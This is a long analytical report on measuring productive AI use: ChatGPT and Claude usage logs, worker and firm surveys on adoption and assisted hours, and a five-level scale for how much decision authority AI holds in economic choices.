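# How much AI is used for productive work, and how soon it may make most economic and informational decisions

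## What counts as productive use, and what counts as a decision made by AI

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing examples and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or computer code. Its best-known product, the chatbot ChatGPT, came out in November 2022. By July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Economists have been trying to work out how much of this use is productive. It is harder to predict how soon AI might make most of the decisions that determine what people read and where money, goods and jobs go.

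Some of the disagreement about how much AI is used and how soon it may make most decisions comes from people defining terms differently. "Using AI" can mean asking one question a month or working with it all day, and "the AI decided" can describe a forecast that a manager ignored or a purchase that nobody reviewed.

### Chatbots, agents and recommender systems

A chatbot replies to typed messages using a large language model, which Chatterji and colleagues describe as a function that takes a string of words and gives a probability for every word that could come next. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further towards replies that people or other models rate as good.

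As a working definition, an agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps, such as editing files or placing orders, instead of only replying. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. A chatbot that looks something up on the web might count as an agent in one survey but not in another, so figures for "agent use" need some care. Delegation means handing over a whole task, including the choices made along the way.

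Recommender systems are older than chatbots and attract less notice. The Council of the European Union's text of the Digital Services Act defines one as a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to users or to set its order and prominence. The definition includes systems that rank search results. Someone who truthfully tells a survey that they never use generative AI may still get most of their news from a feed that software ranks.

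### How many, how intensively and for what

The question of how many use AI has several correct answers, depending on how firms and workers are counted. A hypothetical town has nine corner shops with two workers each and one warehouse with 200. Only the warehouse uses AI, and 50 of its workers use it. The adoption rate among firms is 1 out of 10, or 10%. If each firm counts in proportion to its number of workers, the rate is 200 out of 218, or 92%. The share of workers who use AI is 50 out of 218, or 23%.

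Real surveys differ in much the same way. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of them for the end of 2025. About 18% of American firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and firms that had adopted AI employed about 78% of the workforce. Firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. They also have the highest adoption rates, which probably explains much of the gap between the 18% and 78% figures.

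Adoption rates don't measure how intensively people use AI. In the same worker survey, only 12% had used generative AI daily in the previous week, less than a third of those who used it at all. A better measure of intensity is assisted hours, the share of all working hours during which a worker is using generative AI. Two firms with the same adoption rate can have very different shares of assisted hours if staff at one ask a chatbot a quick question once a week and staff at the other write software with it all day.

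Productive use can also be defined by its purpose, such as whether it is for work. The share of use that is for work can mislead, because it can fall while the amount of work use grows. In the year to June 2025, work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of ChatGPT messages on consumer accounts, but their daily number more than tripled.

### Why "not for work" does not mean "entertainment"

The figures on work-related messages come from an automated classifier. Chatterji and colleagues gave a language model each message, with some of the conversation before it, and asked whether the message seemed likely to be part of "some work/employment". Rewriting a complaint to HR counted as work, but asking whether ice reduces pimples did not.

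The classifier should put messages under "likely not part of work" even when they have a practical purpose, such as asking how to declare the rent from a spare room on a tax return or asking for a lentil recipe. It should also put a request for the chatbot to play an innkeeper in a fantasy game there, though only that request is for entertainment.

To separate production from leisure, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis counts an unpaid activity as household production if someone would pay another person to do it. Cooking and doing taxes count, since people pay cooks and accountants, but watching television and playing games do not, since nobody pays a stranger to do those for them. For chatbots, the rule makes more sense when applied to the activity a message serves than to the message itself, because a recipe, for example, is only a step towards a dinner.

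It also leaves out study. A student can't pay someone else to learn Spanish for them, but an hour of practice with a chatbot is clearly an attempt to get something done. Productive use therefore covers paid work, study and unpaid tasks, and excludes entertainment and companionship. Some uses could fall into either group, depending on the user's purpose. Asking for the lentil recipe is work if the user runs a café, and role-play is productive if the user is practising for a job interview. A classifier has only the text people type, so it will get some of these cases wrong.

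The distinction matters because AI has a large impact outside paid work. Chatterji and colleagues judge this impact to be similar in scale to AI's impact on paid work, and possibly larger.

### Five levels of authority

Engineers have graded how work is divided between people and machines for decades. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out a fuller scheme for choosing which functions to automate, and how far, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). They warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

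For decisions in an economy five levels are enough. A shop that has to reorder its stock can use AI at any of them.

1. AI informs. The software reports that the shop will run out of oat milk on Thursday. The manager decides whether to buy more, how much and from whom.
2. AI recommends. The software proposes forty cartons from the usual wholesaler. The manager can take the suggestion or leave it, and places the order herself.
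3. AI acts after approval. The software fills in the order and sends it once the manager presses a button.
4. AI acts with later review. The order goes out overnight. In the morning the manager reads the list and cancels or corrects whatever looks wrong.
5. AI acts without routine review. Orders go out every night and nobody reads them, unless spending passes a limit or forty crates arrive instead of forty cartons.

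The same forecast could be behind all five. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, and that a very able agent still has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action. So a better model does not by itself move a shop from the second level to the fifth, because somebody has to change the setting and may have reasons not to.

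Feng and colleagues have their own five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These don't exactly match the levels listed above. For example, their approver steps in only for specified risky cases, like a manager who lets the software place orders up to $500 on its own but wants to see larger ones. On the levels used for the shop, her large orders are at the third level and her small ones at the fourth or fifth.

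Formally, the decision passes from the person to the software between the third and fourth levels. In practice, a manager who has to approve three hundred orders quickly may approve them all without reading any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) uses the term "automation bias" for this tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny.

California has tried to write the difference into law. Its new rules on automated decisions, which the law firm Littler says come into force on 1 January 2027, apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they can interpret the output and analyse it along with other information, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The rules concern personal information, so they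 cover decisions about hiring but not about oat milk, though the principle seems right for both. If the person who presses the button never looks at the output, the software is working at the fifth level, even if the procedure manual describes it differently.

The level also depends on whose decision one is counting. A feed's ranking of one video above another is at the fifth level, because no person reviews it. The viewer's choice to watch a video is at the second level, because the feed only recommends it.

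### When AI is central to a kind of decision

AI can become central to a kind of decision in two ways. It meets the share test if it makes most decisions of that kind at the fourth or fifth level. It meets the dependence test if people or firms that decline to use AI can no longer compete.

A group can pass the share test without passing the dependence test. Suppose that software places 80% of all reorders among a town's grocers, who review the orders the next morning or not at all. The grocers easily pass the share test. But one grocer still checks her stock by hand, and her margins are as good as anyone's, because the software does little more than save its users an hour a day. She can decline to use it, so the grocers fail the dependence test.

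Suppose law firms bid to review contracts for large companies. AI reads the documents and flags odd clauses, but a lawyer decides what to do about each one, so AI never goes above the second level. Firms that use AI can quote a third of the old price, and firms without it lose every bid. Every firm therefore needs AI to win this work, even though AI makes almost none of the decisions.

The two cases differ in how easily people could stop using AI. The grocers could switch the software off next week and lose some evenings, but a law firm could stop only if its rivals did too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "passive loss of control" for a scenario in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because society relies too heavily on it for decisions or other important functions. Either kind of reliance could lead to this, and the law firm's might do so even while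 a person still signs everything.

Neither test is easy to apply. A supermarket chain makes many thousands of reorders for each decision to open a branch, so a single count of "all business decisions" would mostly be a count of reorders. For this reason, the share test covers one kind of decision at a time. Even then, if software handles the routine orders and people keep the big ones, software could make most of the decisions while people still control most of the money. Dependence is also a matter of degree, since a firm that refuses AI might lose a little profit for years before it loses its customers.

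### What the four kinds of data can show

Usage logs are AI companies' records of what people type into their products. They show tasks in fine detail and on a far larger scale than any survey, but their main limitation is that they omit everyone who does not use the product. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI warns that leaving out company accounts and Codex, its coding agent, probably under-represents business and technical uses. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses logs from company accounts to count active ChatGPT users by type of job, but it cannot give an adoption rate because it lacks the total number of employees in each role.

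*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) measures the skew by dividing an occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of employment. A ratio of one means the two shares are equal. Computer and mathematical jobs produce 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but make up 3.4% of US employment, a ratio of more than nine. For food preparation workers, the ratio is about 0.08. Collecting more conversations does not correct the skew, because they come from the same unrepresentative group of users. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the logs to match the workforce, the estimated link between exposure to AI and employment shrank by 42% in Microsoft Copilot data and by 93% in Claude data.

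Surveys of workers include people who never use AI, so they can estimate what share of the whole workforce uses it and, with a few more questions, for how many hours. Their main weakness is that they miss AI that workers do not see, such as a forecasting model built into the ordering system. The samples are also often too small to give estimates for detailed occupations. But surveys may detect change early. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), a study of 35 European countries, points out that workers should be able to notice tasks disappearing from their jobs, or new ones being added, before the change shows up in aggregate statistics.

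A manager may well know about the forecasting model, and surveys of firms can show which businesses use AI and in which departments. These surveys mainly miss the AI that staff use without telling anyone. Allen doubts that such unreported use still explains much of the gap between surveys, and points to the wording of the questions. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms about AI in "producing goods or services". When it began asking about AI in any business function, reported adoption among manufacturers more than doubled. Senior executives may also feel some pressure to say their firms use AI.

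Output data (national accounts, productivity statistics and company results) measure what is produced, which is what most people want to know. Their main omission is unpaid work. If AI saves someone an evening on their tax return at home, GDP does not count the time saved. A proposal before the United Nations would value unpaid household work in extended accounts alongside GDP, without changing GDP itself. When output does rise, AI is only one of many possible causes.

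None of these sources routinely records who made a decision. The nearest thing in the ChatGPT logs is a split between "asking" messages, which seek information or advice, and "doing" messages, which request a piece of output. Advice belongs at the first or second level of authority, and a redrafted email usually does too, since the user can still discard it. If a shop manager asks for an order list, such logs can show her request but not whether she read the list before it went to the wholesaler. Evidence on the fourth and fifth levels has to come from the systems that carry decisions out.

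## What people use chatbots for: work, personal tasks and entertainment

The best public evidence on what people do with chatbots comes from OpenAI, mainly because it has access to the messages. Chatterji and colleagues, all but one of them affiliated with the company, classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025 without anyone reading them. OpenAI has since extended the data to September 2026. Most messages on consumer accounts are unrelated to work, but only a small share of them appear to be for entertainment.

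### Classifying a million messages that nobody reads

The researchers drew conversations at random from the Free, Plus and Pro plans and picked one message from each. They excluded people who gave an age under 18, people who had opted out of sharing messages for training, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. Because OpenAI had kept messages for sampling at different rates over the period, they reweighted the sample to match the number of messages people sent each day.

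A tool called Privacy Filter then removed personal details. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. A message like "10 more" can be unclear by itself, but it is a request for more ideas if the user has just asked for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

The model labelled messages by following a fixed set of written instructions, and the researchers saw only the labels. Under separate instructions, it judged whether a message was likely to be part of a job and chose among 24 labels for what the user wanted, such as a translation, a recipe or help with code. It also classified messages as "asking", "doing" or, if they did neither, "expressing".

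To check those labels, Chatterji and colleagues needed messages that people could read, so they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them for research. People and the model each labelled the same sample of conversations, and the researchers report that the two sets of labels correlated highly. The results also looked much the same when the model could answer "uncertain" about whether a message was for work.

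This is decent evidence that the model interprets a message roughly as a person would, but weaker evidence that either correctly identifies why the user sent it. If someone asks for a polite way to turn down an invitation, for example, the invitation could be from a client or a cousin, and a human judge has to guess too. WildChat's users may also write differently from ChatGPT's, because they used a different chatbot and knew they were sharing their conversations.

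### What people wanted in 2025

By the middle of 2025, three topics made up about 77% of messages: practical guidance (29%), seeking information (24%) and writing (24%). Practical guidance is advice fitted to the user, such as a training plan for a first marathon. Seeking information covers facts that are the same for everyone, such as the marathon's qualifying times. Tutoring and teaching, which fall under practical guidance, made up 10% of all messages, and computer programming made up only 4.2%.

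Writing was the most common topic at work, making up about 40% of work-related messages. But only 27% of all messages were work-related, so more than half of the writing requests must have come from outside work. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they had supplied.

Few messages were plainly for amusement or company. Games and role-play made up 0.4% of the total, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. The "expressing" group made up 11%, but it doesn't reliably measure use for company, because 9% of work-related messages were also in that group. Presumably many of those just say "thanks" or "that's better".

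### A smaller share of a much larger total

The work share fell over the year to June 2025 because other uses grew even faster than work did. Chatterji and colleagues give the daily counts, in millions of messages:

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 213 | 716 | 3.4 times |
| Other | 238 | 1,911 | 8.0 times |
| All | 451 | 2,627 | 5.8 times |

Work started at 47% of messages and other uses at 53%. Multiplying each by its growth gives the new share:

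(0.47 × 3.4) ÷ (0.47 × 3.4 + 0.53 × 8.0) = 1.60 ÷ 5.84 ≈ 27%

One person's work share can also fall while her use for work grows. For example, a physiotherapist might use ChatGPT each week for five letters to patients and five personal tasks. A year later, she might use it for 17 letters and 40 personal tasks a week. Work would then make up about 30% of her use, down from 50%, even though she uses it for more than three times as many letters.

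Her case seems fairly typical. New users sent a higher share of non-work messages than older ones, but most of the fall in the share of work messages came from changes within each group of users, including the earliest to sign up. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Many people probably arrive with one use in mind, often from work, and find the others later.

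### The series to September 2026

The share of consumer ChatGPT messages related to work fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the data, was released on 26 October 2026 and covers a million messages a month. OpenAI classified them using the same prompts as in the 2025 paper. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), published by the trade news site PPC Land, examines all 24 spreadsheets in the release.

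The topics shifted too:

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help (code, maths, data) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Everything else | 24.3% | 37.1% |

"Everything else" is what remains after subtracting the four topics above it. In September 2026, most of it was information-seeking, which accounts for about one message in five, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

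Images and other media were the fastest-growing topic. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that part of the recent growth followed the release of a new image generator in April 2026. In Brazil and Colombia, the topic now accounts for more than a tenth of messages. Technical help fell sharply, a decline that Chatterji and colleagues had already seen begin in 2025. They suggested that programming was moving from the chat window to coding agents and other software that connects to the models directly. If so, the fall overstates any decline in the use of AI for technical work.

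OpenAI found that people were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something at work as outside it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, though, that the most common activity in American work requests in early 2026 was making decisions and solving problems, at 21.6%.

The number of work-related messages is almost certainly well above its 2024 level. Their share of all messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, but the total grew more than fivefold in the first year alone. Even if the total had then stopped growing, people would be sending about three times as many work-related messages as in July 2024 (5 × 32.2 ÷ 51.6 ≈ 3.1).

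#### Free and paid plans

About three-quarters of messages on ChatGPT's free plan were unrelated to work in September 2026, compared with 57.6% on Go, a cheap paid plan. Messages on these two plans have moved furthest from work, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI sells advertising only on these two plans.

It makes sense that people who pay would use ChatGPT more for work, since a tool that helps with a job is easier to justify paying for. If work makes up at least as large a share of messages on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans as on Go, then free accounts must send close to 60% of all consumer messages or more, because otherwise the overall work share would be higher than 32.2%. That overall share therefore mostly reflects how people use free accounts.

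#### Why the new figures do not match the 2025 paper

In the 2025 paper, the work share fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. Version 3.0 starts at 51.6% in July 2024, even though the share was falling at the time, and declines to 32% in September 2026. Joining the two series end to end would wrongly suggest that the work share rose from 27% to 32% between June 2025 and September 2026.

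Sample size can't account for a gap of almost five points. Version 3.0 uses a larger sample than the previous version, which used 300,000 messages a month, and OpenAI restated the earlier months when it made the change. With a million messages, the standard error of a share near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000), or 0.05 of a percentage point. Even the one-week samples behind the 2025 figures should have had standard errors well under half a point. The random noise OpenAI adds to protect privacy should also barely change a global share, because OpenAI sets the amount by how much a single message could change the counts.

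A more likely cause is that the two series include different people. The 2025 paper removed users who said they were under 18 but kept those who gave no age. Signals includes only accounts with a declared age of 18 or over, a rule already stated in OpenAI's notes on the first version. Teenagers who never gave an age would therefore be in the paper's sample but not in Signals, and few of their messages would be about paid work. Excluding them would raise the work share in Signals, though nobody has shown that this explains the whole gap.

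The restatement also changed some of the topic trends. In the 2025 paper, information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of messages in a year, but Southern notes that the rise is smaller in the new data. The direction of these trends is therefore more trustworthy than any one number, and comparisons over time should use a single version of the data.

### Claude's users work more

A much larger share of Claude use is for work. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic sorted conversations into work, personal use and coursework. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. These figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks. Personal use was lower in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

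If the number of conversations were the same every day, that would average about 39% over a week. ChatGPT's non-work share of 68% is not quite the same measure, since it is a share of messages instead of conversations and includes coursework. Still, most of the difference is probably real. Claude's users are far more likely than the average worker to have computing jobs, and people choose a chatbot partly for what they plan to do with it.

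Anthropic also classified what each conversation produced, which gives a better idea of its purpose than a topic label does. The most common results were:

| Purpose | Most common outputs, as a share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Work | Documents and reports 20%, explanations 9%, email drafts 7%, analyses and summaries 6% |
| Coursework | Documents and reports 21%, explanations 20%, educational materials 11%, academic papers 6% |
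| Personal | Explanations 25%, recommendations 22%, documents 6% |

Almost half of personal conversations ended in an explanation or a recommendation. Some of the recommendations were for entertainment, such as films, but plenty of the personal use was practical. At weekends people moved from business correspondence and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

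People use the same kind of output for both work and personal tasks. Plans and strategies were 44% for work and 49% personal, and the personal ones were mostly things like travel itineraries and workout schedules. Entertainment shows up in creative writing, more than 80% of which was personal. Anthropic found that this personal writing was mainly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry.

### Company and role-play

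Zao-Sanders (2025) reached a very different conclusion, ranking therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the difference to how Zao-Sanders gathered data, which was by manually collecting posts and articles from places like Reddit and Quora, where people write about uses they find interesting. Few people post about routine uses such as having a chatbot shorten an email, so the ranking probably overstates companionship by a lot.

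However, the ChatGPT figures are likely to understate it. The sample leaves out anyone who gave an age under 18. It also leaves out deleted conversations, and people may be quicker to delete a conversation about a break-up than one about a spreadsheet. Each message is also given only one topic, so if a lonely man chats to ChatGPT every evening about what he is cooking, most of his messages will be counted under recipes.

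The 2025 paper's sampling method underrepresents messages from long conversations. It took one message from each selected conversation, so a conversation of two messages was as likely to be selected as one of two hundred. If nine conversations had a single question each and one role-play had 91 messages, role-play would make up 91% of the messages but only 10% of the sample. The reweighting corrects for how many messages people sent each day, but apparently not for conversation length. If role-play and personal talk tend to run long, their true share of messages is higher than 2.4%, though they would have to run very much longer than other conversations to be a main use of ChatGPT.

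A small share of use can still involve many people. At June 2025 volumes, 2.4% is about 60 million messages a day. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI reversed a decision to retire its GPT-4o model after some users protested that they had formed valuable relationships with it. The following month the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions. Regulators worry about harm to some users, which does not depend on how much of the traffic those users produce.

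None of this covers services built for company and role-play, such as Character.AI and Replika. OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs don't include activity on these services, and logs from general chatbots are a poor guide to it because people who want a fictional companion have good reason to choose a specialised service.

### Is AI mostly a toy?

Two-thirds of consumer ChatGPT messages are not for work, and the work share is still falling. Image-making has grown faster than any other use. These figures seem at first to support some sceptics' claim that people mainly use AI to amuse themselves.

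But the claim depends on treating everything outside paid work as play. A rough estimate for September 2026 can start from the topic shares. According to Southern, information-seeking has about the same share as writing, which would make it about 21%. Subtracting that from the "everything else" row leaves about 16% of messages. These are self-expression (greetings, personal reflection, games and role-play) and messages that fit no other topic or that the classifier could not interpret. The fractions in the next table are guesses about how much of each group is for amusement or company. Technical help, at about 5% of messages, is assumed to include none.

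| Messages | Share of total | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-expression and unclassified | 16% | a quarter | half | all |
| Images and other media | 9% | a quarter | half | all |
| Writing, guidance and information | 70% | none | 1 in 25 | 1 in 10 |
| **Amusement or company, share of all messages** | | **6%** | **15%** | **32%** |

The last group of topics gets a small allowance for amusement because it includes requests such as short stories and names for fantasy football teams. The middle guess leaves about 85% of messages as productive use, with 32% for paid work and 53% for study and unpaid tasks. Even the high guess leaves about two-thirds. These estimates are weakest on idle curiosity. Someone who asks who was president after Lincoln may be doing homework, settling an argument or passing the time. A stricter reader could count several percentage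 points of information-seeking as amusement, but far more would have to be reclassified for amusement to exceed half of all messages.

A message can be productive in this sense and still have little value, since many of these requests only save the user a web search. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), cited by Chatterji and colleagues, used choice experiments to find out what Americans would pay for generative AI. They estimated that its users gained at least $97 billion in 2024 beyond what they paid. That figure doesn't show how much of the benefit came from productive use, because people also pay for entertainment.

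The estimate has two omissions, which bias it in opposite directions. One is companion services. Including them would raise the share of use that is for amusement, possibly by a lot if use is measured in messages. If 20 million people a day each sent 50 messages to such services, that would add a billion messages a day, compared with ChatGPT's 2.6 billion in June 2025. If 15% of ChatGPT's messages were for amusement or company, the share across both would be about 38%. The effect would look much smaller if use were measured in people, because 20 million is less than 2% of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

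Signals also omits business use, since it covers neither company accounts nor Codex. It leaves out education products too, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), so the data understate study as well as work. If the missing messages were all for work and equalled 10% of consumer volume, the work share would rise from 32% to 38%. At 20% it would be 44%, and at about 36% work would make up half of all messages.

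The omission has probably also made the published work share fall faster. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex had largely replaced business use of ChatGPT inside OpenAI, and that a similar but less complete shift was under way elsewhere, particularly in organisations. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. When an employee moves her coding or reports from a personal ChatGPT account to Codex, or to an account her employer pays for, Signals stops counting that work but still counts her personal chats. This lowers the published work share even if she is using AI for work more than ever.

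## How many workers use AI, and for how many hours

Surveys of workers can capture AI use that the logs don't record, because employees can report any AI they knowingly use, whoever pays for it. About 45% of American workers now say they use generative AI for their jobs, but that use takes up about 6% of all working hours.

### How answers about days and minutes become hours

Both figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. It has the same core questions, timing and structure as the government's monthly labour force survey, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home*. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use the RPS to ask about AI every quarter and publish the results as the Generative AI Adoption Tracker.

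The adoption rate in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* comes from a single question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question doesn't specify a time period, so someone who last used AI in the spring can still say yes in the autumn.

People who used AI for their job in the previous week then report whether they used it on one workday, more than one or every workday, and how long they actively used it on those days (less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours). These answers give a lower and an upper bound on each person's assisted hours, and the published figure is the midpoint, according to Bick and colleagues' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*.

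Suppose an accountant works five eight-hour days and uses AI for 15 minutes to an hour each day. Her weekly total is between 1.25 and 5 hours, with a midpoint of about 3.1 hours, or 8% of her week. If her colleague uses it for one to four hours each day, his total is between 5 and 20 hours, with a midpoint of 12.5 hours, or 31% of his week. Anyone who did not use AI counts as zero hours.

The bounds are wide, so the midpoint could be far from the true value. If most people in the one-to-four-hour bracket are closer to one hour than to four, the published share of assisted hours is too high. Agents could make it too low, because a worker who starts an agent and then attends a meeting probably won't count the meeting as time spent actively using AI, even if the agent finishes a report for her during it.

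Bick and colleagues' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* measures time savings with a separate question. Users choose how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without generative AI, in brackets from less than one hour to more than four. The top bracket has no upper limit, so a programmer who saves 15 hours a week gives the same answer as an office manager who saves five.

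### Under six hours a week for the average user

The latest figures in the series are for May 2026. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, gives all three: 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, it assisted 6.3% of working hours, and it saved 2.2% of them. Dividing by the adoption rate gives the averages for users alone, here for a 40-hour week:

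Assisted: 6.3% ÷ 45.2% ≈ 14% of users' hours, or 5.6 hours a week

Saved: 2.2% ÷ 45.2% ≈ 5% of users' hours, or just under 2 hours a week

This calculation assumes that users and non-users work the same number of hours a week. If users worked 42 hours on average and non-users 36, users would spend about 13% of their working time with AI, or 5.4 hours a week. The assumption therefore makes little difference unless the gap in working hours is very large.

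The choice of divisor matters more. Dividing by 45.2% averages over everyone who uses AI for work, including people who did not use it in the week the survey asked about and so count as zero. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used it that week. Dividing by 39.2% instead gives averages of 6.4 assisted hours and 2.2 hours saved for those people.

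By either method, workers do in each hour they spend using AI what would otherwise have taken about an hour and 20 minutes.

The time saved by using AI rose from 1.4% of working hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in May 2026. Nearly all of this growth comes from more people using AI. The same calculation for late 2024, when 31.0% of workers used it, gives 1.8 hours saved per user, compared with 1.9 hours in May 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that users in an earlier round of the survey saved an average of 2.2 hours, the same as the May 2026 average for people who had used AI that week.

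It would be surprising if much better models had made so little difference to each user. One possible explanation is that newcomers save less time than experienced users and pull the average down. Another is that the survey's top bracket has no upper limit, so the survey may miss the gains of the people who benefit most. A programmer whose savings rose from five hours a week to 15 would give the same answer both times.

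### Why so few hours are assisted

Most workers use AI for only some parts of their jobs. In four rounds of the RPS from August 2025 to May 2026, nearly 14,000 workers ticked which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did. Those who used AI at work also ticked the tasks it regularly helped with. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes this use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them.

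The tasks workers most commonly use AI for are reading documents for technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%) and analysing data to identify trends (58%). No one reported using AI to drive a truck, present menus to customers or collect specimens from patients.

Even people who do similar tasks differ a lot in how much they use AI. Age, education and sex explain little of this difference. Experience seems to matter more, since people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. If people gradually learn where it helps, recent adopters should use it more as they gain experience, even if adoption slows.

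The survey also helps explain why writing makes up so much of the use recorded in chat logs. A scientist who asks a chatbot to tidy up some text may be preparing a research report, but software that classifies only the message will probably label it as editing. *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) reports that editing makes up a much smaller share of AI-assisted work in the survey than in the logs.

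### Other surveys give different numbers

The polling company Gallup finds less frequent use in the United States. In autumn 2025, 12% of the workers it surveyed used AI daily and about a quarter used it at least a few times a week, according to Fortune (2026). *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports newer results from a study Gallup ran with two non-profit organisations. In that study, 28% of employees used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work.

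In the euro area, weekly use appears to be much higher. The European Central Bank (ECB) asks about AI in its Consumer Expectations Survey, which covers about 20,000 people a month in 11 countries. In results published in November 2026, 44% of employed respondents used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026). An earlier ECB analysis of the same survey found that AI use at work, at any frequency, doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026).

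The largest of the recent American surveys, from Northeastern University, covered 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026 (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026, *AI and Time at Work*). It found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month. Another 10% had tried it only once or twice, and the researchers did not count them as users.

| Survey | Period | Any use at work | Weekly use | Daily use |
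|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | May 2026 | 45% | 39% (used it last week) | |
| Gallup, workforce survey | Autumn 2025 | Nearly half (at least a few times a year) | About 25% (at least a few times a week) | 12% |
| Gallup, joint study | Published October 2026 | 46% | 28% | |
| ECB | 2026 | 52% | 44% | 18% |
| Northeastern | Summer 2026 | 55% (45% at least monthly) | | |

The RPS and Gallup's joint study report nearly the same share of Americans using AI for work at all, but their figures for weekly use differ by 11 percentage points. Part of this gap probably comes from the reference period. The RPS counts anyone who used AI in one particular week, whether or not they use it every week. Someone who uses it on two random working days a month has about a 40% chance of being counted. If asked how often they use AI, the same person would say a few times a month and would not count as a weekly user.

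In Gallup's joint study, 18% of employees had used AI but did not use it weekly. If they all used it twice a month, those who used it in any given week would make up about 7% of employees, enough to close well over half the gap between the surveys. Some of them must use it less often, though, so other differences between the surveys probably matter too.

Survey estimates of AI use depend partly on wording. In its workforce survey, Gallup asks "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role", according to eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025). The answers include "a few times a week" and "a few times a month", neither of which fits someone who uses AI every Friday. "Artificial intelligence" is a broader term than "generative AI" and should in theory produce higher figures, but people may not think of a spam filter or a route planner when asked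 about it.

The samples differ as well. Gallup surveys people who work for organisations, using a panel it recruits by random selection. The RPS leaves out workers aged 65 and over, who probably use AI less than average. Northeastern includes self-employed and gig workers and recruits online without random selection. Its researchers weight the answers to match the population by age, education and other characteristics, but people who answer online surveys may be keener on new software than others of the same age and education, and weighting can't fully correct for that.

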